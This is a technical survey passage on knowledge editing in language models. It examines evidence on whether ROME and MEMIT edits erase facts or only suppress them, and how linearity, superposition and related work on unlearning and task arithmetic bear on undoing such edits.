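Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for edits to this model. ROME still achieved 99% of the largest possible rise in the new object's probability at layer 6, its default, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

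The scores were so close to the maximum that there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same result with paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, with GPT-2 XL and with the zsRE dataset. They also tried other tasks, such as making the true object less probable without naming a replacement. Tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation, even though one might expect suppressing a fact to work best at the layer that holds it.

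They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at others. If that is right, much of what produced the original answer is still in weights that the edit didn't change, which supports the view that the edit suppresses the fact rather than erasing it. They leave testing this hypothesis to future work, and tracing can't confirm it because it measures which hidden states carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, not which weights store it.

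### One mask for thousands of edits

*One Mask to Rule Them All*, by Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, tests survival more directly by switching off part of the edited matrix. They multiply the matrix W' entry by entry with a mask K of the same shape, which contains only zeros and ones:

$$W_{\text{masked}} = W' \odot K$$

A zero in the mask deletes the whole weight, both the original number and whatever the edit added to it, so the mask can't restore the original.

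The same mask has to work for every edit. For ROME, Holmov and colleagues trained it on 3,000 separate edits from ten CounterFact relations, each with its own edited matrix. Training changes only the mask, and minimises

$$\beta D + \max(0,\ z - 0.1) + \max\left(0,\ 3 - \log\frac{P(o \mid x)}{P(o' \mid x)}\right)$$

D is the KL divergence between the output distributions of the original model and the masked one, and β is a constant weight. The second term penalises the mask if z, the share of entries it removes, exceeds 10%. The third term is zero once the original object o is about 20 times (e³) as probable as the new object o' on the prompt x. During training, the mask's entries can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a threshold then sets each one to 0 or 1.

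The MEMIT experiment edited 1,000 facts in one batch, trained a mask on only the last edited layer, and then applied that mask to a second batch of 1,000 different facts. Because the mask was trained on a single edited matrix, this part of the study gives weaker evidence that one mask suits many matrices.

The table gives results for edits not used in training. The models are GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). The last column shows perplexity for the original, edited and masked models, in that order.

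| Method and model | Entries removed | Original object beats the new one | Top token matches the original model's | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% | 17.8 → 44.5 → 25.7 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 | 10.0% | 79% | 72% | 9.5 → 9.6 → 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 68% | 66% | 7.4 → 8.1 → 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% | 17.8 → 17.9 → 19.0 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 65% | 9.5 → 10.8 → 12.5 |
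| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% | 7.4 → 7.7 → 7.7 |

Before masking, the original object was ahead in at most 7.2% of cases, and the top token matched in at most 14.4%.

On GPT-2 XL, the ROME mask did almost as well on unseen edits (82%) as on the training edits (83%). The gap was wider on the other models. On Qwen2.5, the result fell from 87% on training edits to 68% on unseen ones, so some of what that mask learned applied only to its training facts.

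The mask raised perplexity in four of the six rows. The worst case was MEMIT on Llama 3.2, where the masked model's perplexity was about a third above the original's. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the mask lowered average perplexity from 44.5 to 25.7. It also lowered perplexity from 21.8 million to 55 in one collapsed model, which the 44.5 average must exclude, since that model alone would push the average into the thousands. Caddeo and colleagues found that a typical ROME edit to GPT-2 XL hardly changes perplexity, so the 44.5 probably comes from a minority of badly damaged models. For a typical edit, the mask may well raise perplexity from about 18 to about 26.

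### Whether the mask uncovers the fact or supplies it

Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts rather than erase them. But they trained the mask on the original answers, with the original model as a guide, so the mask may have learned answers that the edited model no longer contains. A mask for GPT-2 XL selects about a million entries out of ten million, which gives it ample capacity to do so.

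This can't fully explain the results on unseen edits, whose answers the training never used. But those edits come from the same ten relations, and the 1,700 ROME test facts share only 204 original objects. A mask that had only learned to favour common answers such as "French" would still have got some unseen facts right.

A test on 1,000 ROME edits from ten other relations partly answers this. The original object scored higher than the new one in 77% of cases on GPT-2 XL, only five points lower than before, but in 59% on Llama 3.2, down from 79%. The Llama figure is not far above the roughly 50% we would expect if the fact were gone, although some of the drop may come from edits that the mask failed to cancel. There are no top-token figures for this test.

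Repairs that never use the original answers are better evidence that the fact survives the edit. Holmov and colleagues also deleted entries of the edited matrix by size alone, with no training. After they deleted roughly 40% of the entries in GPT-2 XL, or 50% in Llama 3.2, the model preferred the original object to the edited one in about 90% of cases. Removing the largest singular components after a ROME edit also restores most of the original next tokens. Neither method uses any information about the fact, so neither could have supplied an answer that the rest of the model didn't already favour.

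Ranking the original object above the new one is also a weaker result than restoring the model. If the test facts resemble the rest of CounterFact, the masked GPT-2 XL's score of 82% may be slightly higher than the unedited model's.

The top-token match is stricter, and 60% to 78% of the masked models' answers pass. But as with the singular-component cuts, a matching token doesn't necessarily express the fact. For MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, the top token matched in 78% of cases, but the original object was more probable than the new one in only 74%, so in at least 4% of cases the matching token was not the original object. The unedited GPT-2 XL gave the true object an average probability of only 4.5%, so for many prompts it probably wasn't the top token even before the edit. Restricting the test to facts that the original model answered correctly would remove this doubt.

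It would also help to know how many answers the mask changes in an unedited model, which Holmov and colleagues don't report. If it changed 20%, for example, most of the failures in the table could come from the mask damaging the model rather than the edit erasing facts.

The mask mostly leaves the edit's largest changes in place. Only 18% of the entries it removes are among those that ROME changed heavily, and in GPT-2 XL the average change at the removed entries was a tenth of the average over the whole matrix. The removed entries are concentrated in certain output dimensions, and in one of them the mask deletes 74.6% of the weights. Holmov and colleagues take this as a sign that all edits depend on the same pathway. The mask could equally be a learned change to the original weights that happens to offset a typical edit. To succeed on unseen facts, such a change would still have to reveal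 an old answer from elsewhere in the network, so which explanation is right matters more for how edits work than for whether facts survive them.

### Over-attention

Holmov and colleagues propose that the suppression comes from what they call over-attention. In their account, the edited layer produces an exaggerated signal, and later attention layers respond to it so strongly that the original fact can't reach the output.

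The logit lens converts a vector from inside the network into token scores as if it were the final vector. By this measure, a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL raised the edited block's contribution to the target object's score from 0.13 to 4.55. Attention contributions then rose sharply in the layers that followed, while later MLP blocks behaved much the same for original and edited facts. In Llama 3.2, the rise came in attention layers 19 to 21. Applying the mask removed most of the extra attention contribution in GPT-2 XL and all of the late rise in Llama 3.2.

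We would expect most of this on either account. ROME changes the vector at the subject's last token, but the model predicts the next word at the end of the prompt. Only attention moves information between positions, so the effect of any successful edit of this kind has to pass through attention. If the mask weakens the new value at its source, attention has less to carry, so the fall in attention's contribution doesn't show that over-attention was holding back the old fact.

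The Llama 3.2 figures are also hard to interpret. After a ROME edit, the new object had an average probability of about 0.02%, which is implausibly low for the answer the edited model is supposed to give. The analysis may have scored the wrong form of the word, so the GPT-2 XL results deserve more weight.

In another experiment, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask active during editing with ROME, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the weights the mask removes. But more than a third of the edits still succeeded, and ROME's formula assumes the whole matrix is available. A comparison with a random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop is specific to these weights. Even if a mask blocked every edit at one layer, someone could still edit another, since ROME works at nearly every layer.

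The term over-attention comes from an earlier study of side effects, *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025). It found that some attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) focus too strongly on the edited subject. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the model may also answer "New York" when asked about the tower's colour. In tests on GPT-J, the right answer to such questions scored higher than the answer introduced by the edit 79.7% of the time before editing, but only 11.9% of the time after single ROME edits.

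Wang and colleagues then added a penalty to the editing method that limits the excess attention. The right answer now won in 27.8% of those questions, while success on the edit prompt fell only from 99.88% to 99.76% and the paraphrase score from 99.6% to 96.4%. If edits succeeded because of over-attention, limiting it should have lowered these scores more. The result isn't conclusive, because the penalty applies only to some heads, and attention weights aren't the same as the contributions to token scores that the mask study measured.

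Wang and colleagues also found direct evidence that other facts about the edited subject survive. When they replaced the edited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers with the original model's, the probability of the right answers rose on both of their tests for side effects, by 29% and 739% in relative terms. One of these tests covers other properties of the edited subject, which have almost the same keys as the edited fact. The edited model therefore still had information about those properties.

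*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) suggests that edits may create shortcuts that ignore meaning. In its example, the edited model tends to give the new object whether the prompt uses "is" or "is not". This looks more like a strong link from the subject to one word than a revised fact. The behavior is consistent with the edit suppressing the old fact, but it provides little evidence about whether that fact is still in the network.

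*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) analyses only facts that the original model got right, which avoids one weakness of the mask study. It uses 120 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 (7 billion weights) to measure how much each layer contributed to the probability of the old and new objects. As in the mask study, attention in the middle and later layers did most to promote the new object. But support for the original object fell in both the attention layers and the MLP blocks, which fits poorly with the claim that MLP blocks still process the old fact much as before.

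Cao and colleagues call this drop in support for the old object "suppression", although overwriting would also cause it. They found a similar pattern when the edit was only text in the prompt, which changes no weights and so can't have overwritten anything. We therefore can't determine from the pattern alone whether a weight edit suppressed the original fact or overwrote it.

### Original answers that return in context

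An edited model sometimes goes back to the original answer when the prompt contains extra text. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. They edited facts that the models had answered correctly, then tested the edited models with three kinds of added context, all related to the original answer.

On Llama 3 (8 billion weights) with CounterFact facts, the original answer returned in 38% to 62% of test cases after ROME edits, depending on the kind of context. The range was 37% to 53% for MEMIT and 35% to 73% for AlphaEdit. All three methods had scored 100% on the plain edit prompts, so the usual tests had missed the problem.

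These percentages don't show how often edits fail in ordinary use, because Xie and colleagues kept only the cases in which the added context had already brought back the original answer after a ROME, MEMIT or MEND edit. The context also reveals the original answer, so the model may partly be copying it from the prompt. Adding text about a third, wrong object would show how much of the effect is copying.

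To find out how the old answer returns, they decoded the model's internal vectors. At the subject's last token, the original object scored lower than the new one throughout the early layers, even with the added context. It scored higher only at the end of the prompt, in later layers, where certain attention heads carried it. Switching off those heads after ROME edits to Llama 3 reduced the original object's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new object's from 16% to 21%.

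These results are consistent with an edit that replaces the fact at the subject's last token but leaves the model another way to produce the old answer. But the same heads could carry a word copied from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't establish that the old answer came from the weights. The mask and the deletions by size test this better because they don't change the prompt.

### A comparison with unlearning

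Researchers who try to make models forget content face the same question, since a model that no longer produces the content may still contain it. One test is to train the model further and see whether the content comes back. The natural benchmark is a model trained from scratch without that content.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports further training of a Llama 2 model that had unlearned part of TOFU, a dataset about invented authors. This training included the forgotten material, so any model would have learned some of it. The content returned quickly after three standard unlearning methods and more slowly after the paper's own method. Even then, it returned faster than in a model that had never seen it, which is evidence that it had survived unlearning.

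*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a method that held up much better. After further training on other data, the model answered only 3% of questions about the forgotten content correctly. In a harder test, the experimenters retrained it on two of five forgotten topics and asked about the other three. Accuracy on those three was 5%, rising to 15% after five times as much training.

Testing on topics that the retraining left out resembles testing the mask on unseen edits, because the repair can't supply the answers itself. A high score is good evidence that the content survived, but a low score is weaker evidence that it's gone, since a different repair might still have recovered it.

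Results on unlearning don't apply directly to edits. Unlearning usually adjusts many weights over many training steps, whereas a ROME edit changes a single matrix, so the old fact could survive in far more of the network.

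## Whether small weight changes act linearly and separately

A repair can also fail because weight changes don't simply add up. Three claims about this are easy to confuse:

1. The edited matrix is linear in its input and in its updates. For any input q, $(W + D_1 + D_2)q = Wq + D_1q + D_2q$, however large the updates are. This is exact.
2. The output of the whole network is nearly linear in a small change to the weights. This is an approximation, and it gets worse as the change grows.
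3. Different facts use nearly orthogonal directions, so an update for one fact barely affects the others. Only measurements on real models can confirm or refute this.

ROME's formula relies on one matrix being exactly linear. The rest of the network can be nonlinear, because ROME finds the new value vector by gradient search through the full network.

### Two updates at once

Let f be one output of the network, such as the score of "French" on one prompt. Write the updates $D_1$ and $D_2$ as long vectors that list the change to every weight. If J contains the first derivatives of f with respect to the weights and H the second derivatives, then to second order

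$$f(\theta + D_1 + D_2) \approx f(\theta) + J(D_1 + D_2) + \tfrac12 D_1^\top H D_1 + \tfrac12 D_2^\top H D_2 + D_1^\top H D_2$$

Subtracting the same expansion for $f(\theta + D_2)$ gives the difference that $D_1$ makes while $D_2$ is in place:

$$f(\theta + D_1 + D_2) - f(\theta + D_2) \approx J D_1 + \tfrac12 D_1^\top H D_1 + D_1^\top H D_2$$

The terms $JD_1$ and $\tfrac12 D_1^\top H D_1$ are the effect $D_1$ would have by itself. The cross term $D_1^\top H D_2$ also depends on $D_2$, so removing $D_1$ changes the output by a different amount than adding it did.

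In a network with two weights in a row, the effect of removing one edit can depend on another edit. Suppose the output is $w_1 w_2$ and both weights equal 1. Edit $D_1$ adds 0.5 to $w_1$, which raises the output from 1 to 1.5. Edit $D_2$ then adds 0.5 to $w_2$, which raises the output to 2.25. Removing $D_1$ lowers the output by 0.75, to 1.5, even though adding it raised the output by only 0.5. The extra 0.25 is the cross term, the product of the two weight changes. If each edit added 0.05 instead of 0.5, the cross term would be 5% of the direct effect of $D_1$ rather than 50%.

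Subtracting $D_1$ still leaves exactly $\theta + D_2$, but how $D_1$ changed the outputs when it was added doesn't predict how removing it later will change them. This effect is separate from the interference between two ROME edits, which arises because the editor computes the second update in a network that already contains the first.

H is far too large to write down, but anyone who has the original weights and both updates can estimate the cross term by running the model four times:

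$$D_1^\top H D_2 \approx f(\theta + D_1 + D_2) - f(\theta + D_1) - f(\theta + D_2) + f(\theta)$$

If both updates change the same matrix, and only one token's vector matters, the cross term simplifies to $(D_1q)^\top G\,(D_2q)$, where G contains the second derivatives of f with respect to the matrix's output. The term is zero when either update doesn't change the matrix's output for the input q. The effects of updates that act on separate input directions can therefore add even if the network responds nonlinearly. Separate directions help less with MEMIT, because an update in layer 3 also changes the inputs to layers 4 to 8.

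Many edits are probably too large for a first-order approximation. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME update almost completely determines the edited matrix's largest singular component, so its effect along its own direction is comparable to the original matrix's strongest effect. Wedin's condition for removing an edit from a matrix requires a large update, so evidence that an edit is easy to remove is also evidence that it is too large for a linear approximation.

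### Different weights, same behaviour

A repairer can't determine the original weights from behaviour alone, even with a perfect match. Swapping two keys along with their values leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but the resulting weights are usually far from the originals. Weights close to the originals can also produce the same behaviour, because some weights can change continuously without affecting the outputs.

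GPT-2 XL gives an exact example inside the matrix that ROME edits. Before any later layer reads a vector, the model normalises it, and one step of this is to subtract the average of its entries. The vector (1, 2, 6) has an average of 3 and becomes (−2, −1, 3). Adding 5 to every entry gives (6, 7, 11), which has an average of 8 and also becomes (−2, −1, 3). So the model behaves identically on every prompt if we replace W with

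$$W + \mathbf{1}\,r^\top$$

where **1** is a column of 1,600 ones and r is any row of 6,400 numbers, however small. That leaves 6,400 numbers in this one matrix that no test of behaviour can determine.

Llama models don't subtract the average, so they lack this freedom. But in either design, an attention head uses its value matrix and output matrix only through their product. Multiplying one by 1.01 and dividing the other by 1.01 changes both matrices but not the model's output.

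An error that a repair leaves in the weights may thus be harmless, and the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of how differently the models behave. Some internal properties, however, do seem to depend only on behaviour. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, point to a theoretical result that, under suitable conditions, if models give the same next-token probabilities, either all of them represent a relation linearly or none does.

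### Task arithmetic

The best-known test of whether the effects of weight changes add together comes from fine-tuning on whole tasks. A task vector τ is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it. Ilharco and colleagues observed that adding several task vectors to a model often makes it good at all the tasks, and that subtracting one makes it worse at that task. A common explanation was that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network's output stays roughly linear in them.

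Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this explanation on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They fine-tuned three sizes of CLIP on eight image datasets, including cars, traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite photographs. They then put the same task vectors into a linear approximation of the network:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x; \theta_0 + \tau) = f(x; \theta_0) + \tau^\top \nabla_\theta f(x; \theta_0)$$

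If fine-tuning had stayed in the linear range, the real network and this approximation would perform about equally well. The table gives average percent accuracy over the eight tasks for the smallest and largest models. "Adding" means adding all eight task vectors at once. "Subtracting" means subtracting one task's vector and measuring accuracy on that task, where lower is better, while requiring the model to keep 95% of its accuracy on ImageNet, a general image dataset.

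| | Adding, smallest | Adding, largest | Subtracting, smallest | Subtracting, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 48.4 | 64.4 | 48.4 | 64.4 |
| Real network | 71.4 | 85.1 | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| Same vectors, linear approximation | 57.1 | 75.2 | 14.8 | 12.1 |
| Vectors trained in the linear approximation | 76.5 | 88.5 | 10.9 | 7.9 |

When task vectors are added, the linear approximation loses about 14 points on the smallest model and 10 on the largest. The network's nonlinear response therefore contributes a good deal, and the linear explanation is wrong for these models. But vectors trained within the linear approximation from the start combine better than ordinary ones, which suggests that linearity helps even though task arithmetic doesn't require it.

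What it does require, according to Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, is weight disentanglement. Each task vector should change the network's outputs only on its own task's inputs:

$$f\Big(x; \theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t \tau_t\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x; \theta_0 + \alpha_t \tau_t) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to task } t \\ f(x; \theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to none of the tasks} \end{cases}$$

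The numbers $\alpha_t$ set how much of each vector to add. The response to a single vector can be as nonlinear as it likes. To measure departures from this ideal for two tasks, they define the disentanglement error

$$\xi(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \sum_{t=1}^{2} \text{share of task } t\text{'s inputs on which } f(x; \theta_0 + \alpha_t\tau_t) \text{ and } f(x; \theta_0 + \alpha_1\tau_1 + \alpha_2\tau_2) \text{ disagree}$$

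When both α equal 1, the t = 2 term is the share of task 2 predictions that change when the stored vector for task 1 is subtracted. This directly measures the side effects of undoing one update while keeping another, but nobody seems to have published it for pairs of factual edits.

In CLIP, the error was small near the original weights and rose once the α values exceeded 1. Pretraining creates this separation. When the experimenters instead fine-tuned randomly initialised copies of the smallest model, the copies averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but adding the eight vectors gave 5.5%, hardly better than the 5.3% before training.

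These results are encouraging for undoing edits, but they apply to tasks with no inputs in common. Photographs of cars and handwritten digits are easier to keep separate than two facts of the same kind, such as the mother tongues of Danielle Darrieux and Léon Blum. Also, undoing an edit only has to return the weights to $\theta_0$, whereas subtracting a task vector from a model that never contained it moves them to $\theta_0 - \tau$, on the opposite side of $\theta_0$ from $\theta_0 + \tau$, and relies on the network responding roughly linearly there.

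Later work has mostly tried to produce disentanglement instead of assuming it. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) defines it as a property of a set of task vectors, not of the network, which makes sense because the same network can separate one pair of updates and mix up another. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) notes that overlapping task vectors often conflict when simply added. It proposes a penalty during linearised fine-tuning that uses curvature information in place of the other tasks' data. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) confines its theory to a network's linear layers, the kind of layer that ROME and MEMIT edit. All of these approaches shape the update while it is being made, so they are not available to someone repairing an existing edit.

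### Decoding relations with a linear map

A different kind of linearity concerns the network's internal vectors. ROME and MEMIT work by changing the vector at the subject's last token, so their effect depends on how the rest of the network turns that vector into an answer.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a single linear map per relation could do the same job. If s is the subject's vector at some middle layer and o the final vector from which the model predicts the object, they look for a matrix $W_r$ and a vector $b_r$ such that

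$$o \approx \beta W_r s + b_r$$

for every subject of the relation r. They don't train this map. $W_r$ is the network's own table of derivatives of o with respect to s, averaged over eight examples, and $b_r$ is the matching average offset. The constant β makes the map steeper, because the derivatives underestimate how much o really changes.

Hernandez and colleagues tested linear maps on 47 relations in GPT-J, using only facts that the model got right. For almost half of the relations, the linear map chose the same first token as the full model for more than 60% of subjects, but it failed badly on others. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method they tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The worst failures were on relations whose objects are names of people or companies. They suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers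 for a linear encoding at a single layer.

The map also worked in reverse. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they added $W_r^{-1}(o' - o)$ to his vector, using an approximate inverse. Such interventions tended to succeed on the relations where the map predicted the model's answers well (a correlation of 0.84). This is evidence that the model's answers depend on the directions the map picks out.

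This result is only limited evidence about edits, because it shows linearity in the subject's vector s, not in the weights. A good linear map implies that changes to s add up, which would make the cross term between two updates to the same matrix small. But Hernandez and colleagues score only the top token, and for GPT-J they had to scale up the network's derivatives by a factor β of 2.25. The derivatives therefore gave roughly the right direction of change but less than half of its size. They attribute this partly to normalisation, which removes differences in scale.

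A bad score doesn't prove that the network responds nonlinearly either. One map has to fit all subjects of a relation, and the network's response to a small change in each company's vector could be almost linear but with a different matrix for each company.

In another experiment, GPT-J received prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked for the capital. The model's top answer was right 2% of the time, while applying the linear map to the subject's vector gave the right answer 54% of the time. The right answer can evidently be present inside a model that doesn't output it. But the falsehood in this experiment was in the prompt, whereas a ROME edit changes the subject's vector itself, so applying the map to the edited vector might give only the new object.

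In October 2026, Rohweder and colleagues repeated the measurement on a newer model, OLMo-3 with 7 billion weights, and found the same wide spread. The linear map matched the model's answer for 87.5% of capital cities and 7.5% of people's fathers. They then tried to predict the map's score on each of 28 relations without looking at the relation. For each subject, they used the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and derivatives at other subjects of the same type to rank words by how strongly the subject's vector favoured them. The linear map tended to work better when the model's answer ranked higher (a rank correlation of 0.74).

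This suggests that linearity depends largely on how prominent the answer is in the subject's vector, so it could differ between two facts with the same relation. The relations for fathers, mothers and chief executives scored lower than the correlation predicted, and each has hundreds of possible answers. The relation for universities scored higher, partly because the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A linear map can reproduce that token without containing any information about the person.

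### How much the keys of different facts overlap

Removing one ROME edit leaves another undisturbed only if $k_1^\top C^{-1} k_2 = 0$, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the two facts' keys and C is the second-moment matrix of ordinary keys. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, measured how close real models come to this. Their overlap coefficient is

$$p(k_i, k_j) = \frac{k_i^\top C^{-1} k_j}{k_i^\top C^{-1} k_i}$$

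Spillover is the fraction of an edit's change at key $k_i$ that also reaches key $k_j$. It is 0 when none of the change reaches $k_j$ and 1 when the edit moves both facts' values equally.

Hu and colleagues computed the overlap for every pair among 128 CounterFact subjects, in all layers of 11 models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. Every layer of every model had some nonzero overlaps. Most values were very close to zero, but a few were large. They describe this as superposition, meaning that a network stores more features than it has dimensions and so can't give each one its own orthogonal direction.

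The cluster around zero is less informative than it looks, because the definition of p nearly guarantees it. If C is the average of $qq^\top$ over keys q from ordinary text, as in ROME, then the average of $p(k, q)^2$ over those keys is exactly $1/(k^\top C^{-1} k)$. The denominator averages 6,400 for a matrix with 6,400 inputs, so a typical overlap is about 1/80 even if the model has not learned to separate facts. This agrees with their finding that angles between keys cluster around 90 degrees after the transformation by $C^{-1/2}$ but not before it. Subjects of factual statements aren't a random sample of text, so their overlaps could still be larger than 1/80, and large overlaps are the ones that matter for undoing edits.

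Hu and colleagues also report that larger models have less superposition and that later layers have more. They base this on kurtosis, which measures how sharply peaked and heavy-tailed a distribution is. But kurtosis doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every overlap would double all the spillover without changing the kurtosis. The typical size of an overlap, or the share of pairs above 0.1, would be a more direct measure of superposition.

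Hu and colleagues' most striking example is a pair of Russian names, Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. In the first layer of four models, the overlap between them exceeded 0.95, and in GPT-J it was 1.00. An edit there that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would do the same to Bukovsky's. The overlap more likely comes from the names' shared last token than from the close relation in meaning that Hu and colleagues suggest. Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 also share a last token, and their overlap was also 1.00. In the first layer, the key at a subject's last token contains little information from earlier tokens. ROME and MEMIT normally edit later layers, where the full name has more influence on the key, so the first layer probably exaggerates the problem for these pairs.

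Subtracting a stored update also reverses its spillover, so with that method overlap is harmful only when a separate edit to Bukovsky should stay. Overlap also spreads errors from an inverse edit. If the restored value for Mayakovsky is off by a vector $e$, Bukovsky's value is off by $p\,e$.

### Edits that distort related facts

Facts have more in common than the overlap between pairs of keys captures. For example, the months of the year form a ring in the internal vectors of some language models, which may use that ring to answer many questions.

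Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied what edits do to such structures. They trained a two-layer transformer on an invented world of 2,048 entities arranged in three random circular orders. For each order, the model learned eight relations, such as "two places clockwise". Its internal vectors came to form rings too. Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to change single facts and measured how far the distances between entities shifted:

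$$R = \frac{\|D_{\text{edited}} - D_{\text{original}}\|}{\|D_{\text{original}}\|}$$

Here, each entry of D is the distance between two entities' vectors. The table shows what happened to facts from a circular order that the editor was supposed to preserve, by the number of places between the old and new objects.

| Places between old and new object | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in recall (percentage points) | −1.9 | −66.7 | −75.5 | −75.4 |
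| Distortion R | 1.8 | 20.8 | 25.3 | 27.3 |

Moving an object by one place did little damage, but moving it by two destroyed most of the model's knowledge. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered recall by about 22 points on average. Across those corrections, distortion and loss of accuracy were closely correlated ($r^2$ = 0.905). Nishi and colleagues call the loss of the ring "representation shattering" and suggest that it causes the damage, though they don't claim to have proved this.

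The size of the edits may be part of the explanation. Taken literally, an R of 20.8 means that the change in the distances was about 21 times as large as the distances themselves, which is too large for any linear approximation to hold. R also rises when the ring grows without changing shape. If every distance tripled, R would be 2, which may be why an R of 1.8 did so little harm.

To see whether this happens in a full-sized model, the study used MEMIT to edit the order of the months in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. For example, the month eight months after January is September, and the edits changed it to August, July or June. After 36 edits in batches of four, answers further from the right ones had distorted the ring of months more and made the model do worse on a general reasoning test. The decline was gradual, unlike the sudden collapse in the small model. A set of 36 false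 statements about 12 months is also much more concentrated on one structure than a typical factual edit.

Subtracting the stored updates would restore both the weights and the ring. An inverse edit might not, because it targets one answer and has to move the object back by the same number of places, which by this account could damage the ring further. Nishi and colleagues didn't try to reverse their edits, but this could be tested simply by measuring R before the edit, after it, and after an inverse edit.

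### Removing the influence of training data

Sometimes the unwanted change comes from bad training examples rather than a deliberate edit. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (Tanno, Pradier and colleagues, 2022) uses a local approximation to remove the influence of such examples, and its assumptions are explicit.

Their starting point is Bayes' rule. Let T be the training set and B the bad examples in it. If the examples are independent given the weights, then

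$$p(\theta \mid T \text{ without } B) \;\propto\; \frac{p(\theta \mid T)}{p(B \mid \theta)}$$

The posterior $p(\theta \mid T)$ describes which weights are plausible after training on T. Dividing it by the likelihood of B gives the posterior for a training set that never contained B. This much is exact, but nobody can compute the posterior of a large network, so the method replaces it with a bell curve centred on the trained weights $\hat\theta$. The repaired weights are those that minimise

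$$\log p(B \mid \theta) + \frac{N}{2}(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top F\,(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

where N is the number of training examples and F, the Fisher information matrix, estimates how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the weights change. The log-likelihood term makes the bad examples less probable, and the quadratic term holds the weights close to where they were.

A model with one weight, θ, estimates the average of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Training gives $\hat\theta = 2$. Each number x contributes $-\tfrac12(x - \theta)^2$ to the log-likelihood, so F is 1. To remove the 5, we minimise $-\tfrac12(5 - \theta)^2 + 2(\theta - 2)^2$. The minimum is at θ = 1, exactly the average of the remaining numbers.

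The result is exact here because the log-likelihood is quadratic and F is its true curvature. A common shortcut estimates F from the squared gradients of the training examples, which here gives (1 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3. The repaired weight is then about 1.73, so most of the influence of the 5 remains.

To find bad examples to remove, Tanno and colleagues briefly train the model on some of its corrected mistakes, with the same quadratic penalty, and look for training examples that become less probable. Those examples conflict with the corrections. In tests on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10) with deliberately swapped labels, this method found the mislabelled images sooner than earlier methods.

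They then deleted the influence of the worst 15% of training examples. On MNIST, their method gave a considerably better balance between fixing mistakes and keeping correct answers than an older method that takes a single step, computed from the gradient and curvature at the trained weights. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network, it fixed up to 5% more of the mistakes but did less than 1% worse on the other images.

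The approximation can fail in several ways. It assumes that training ended at a peak of the posterior, but the experimenters stopped training early, as is usual. It also assumes that the curvature stays constant over the whole distance the weights move, which is doubtful when 15% of the data must be removed. And $\log p(B \mid \theta)$ has no lower limit, so the search can keep making the bad examples less probable wherever the quadratic penalty is too weak. Tanno and colleagues stop this search early too.

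To save memory, some methods keep only the diagonal of F, which drops all interactions between weights. Suppose a network outputs $w_1w_2$ and the target output is 1. At $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same small amount hardly changes the output, while raising both by that amount changes it much more. A diagonal F penalises the two moves equally. In a transformer, where many weights can compensate for one another, this error could be large.

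The method also has a different goal from undoing an edit. It aims for the model that training without B would have produced, and it needs the bad examples to do so. A ROME update doesn't come from training on an example, so dividing by the likelihood of the edited statement wouldn't cancel it. Tanno and colleagues point out that even retraining on clean data can give a drastically different model, because of random initialisation and noise in training. Their approximation avoids this by staying near $\hat\theta$, but in an edited model $\hat\theta$ would be the edited weights, and staying near them doesn't restore the original ones.

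### What each method assumes

Most methods for undoing an edit require different facts, or different edits, to occupy separate directions, and the evidence for this is mixed. The exceptions are the methods that restore a complete record. Few methods require the whole network to respond linearly.

| Method | Near-linear response of the whole network | Separate directions | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
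| Subtracting a stored update, with no later changes | No | No | A complete record of the update |
| Subtracting one stored update and keeping later edits | Only to predict the effect on outputs | Yes, between the edits' keys | A complete record of that update |
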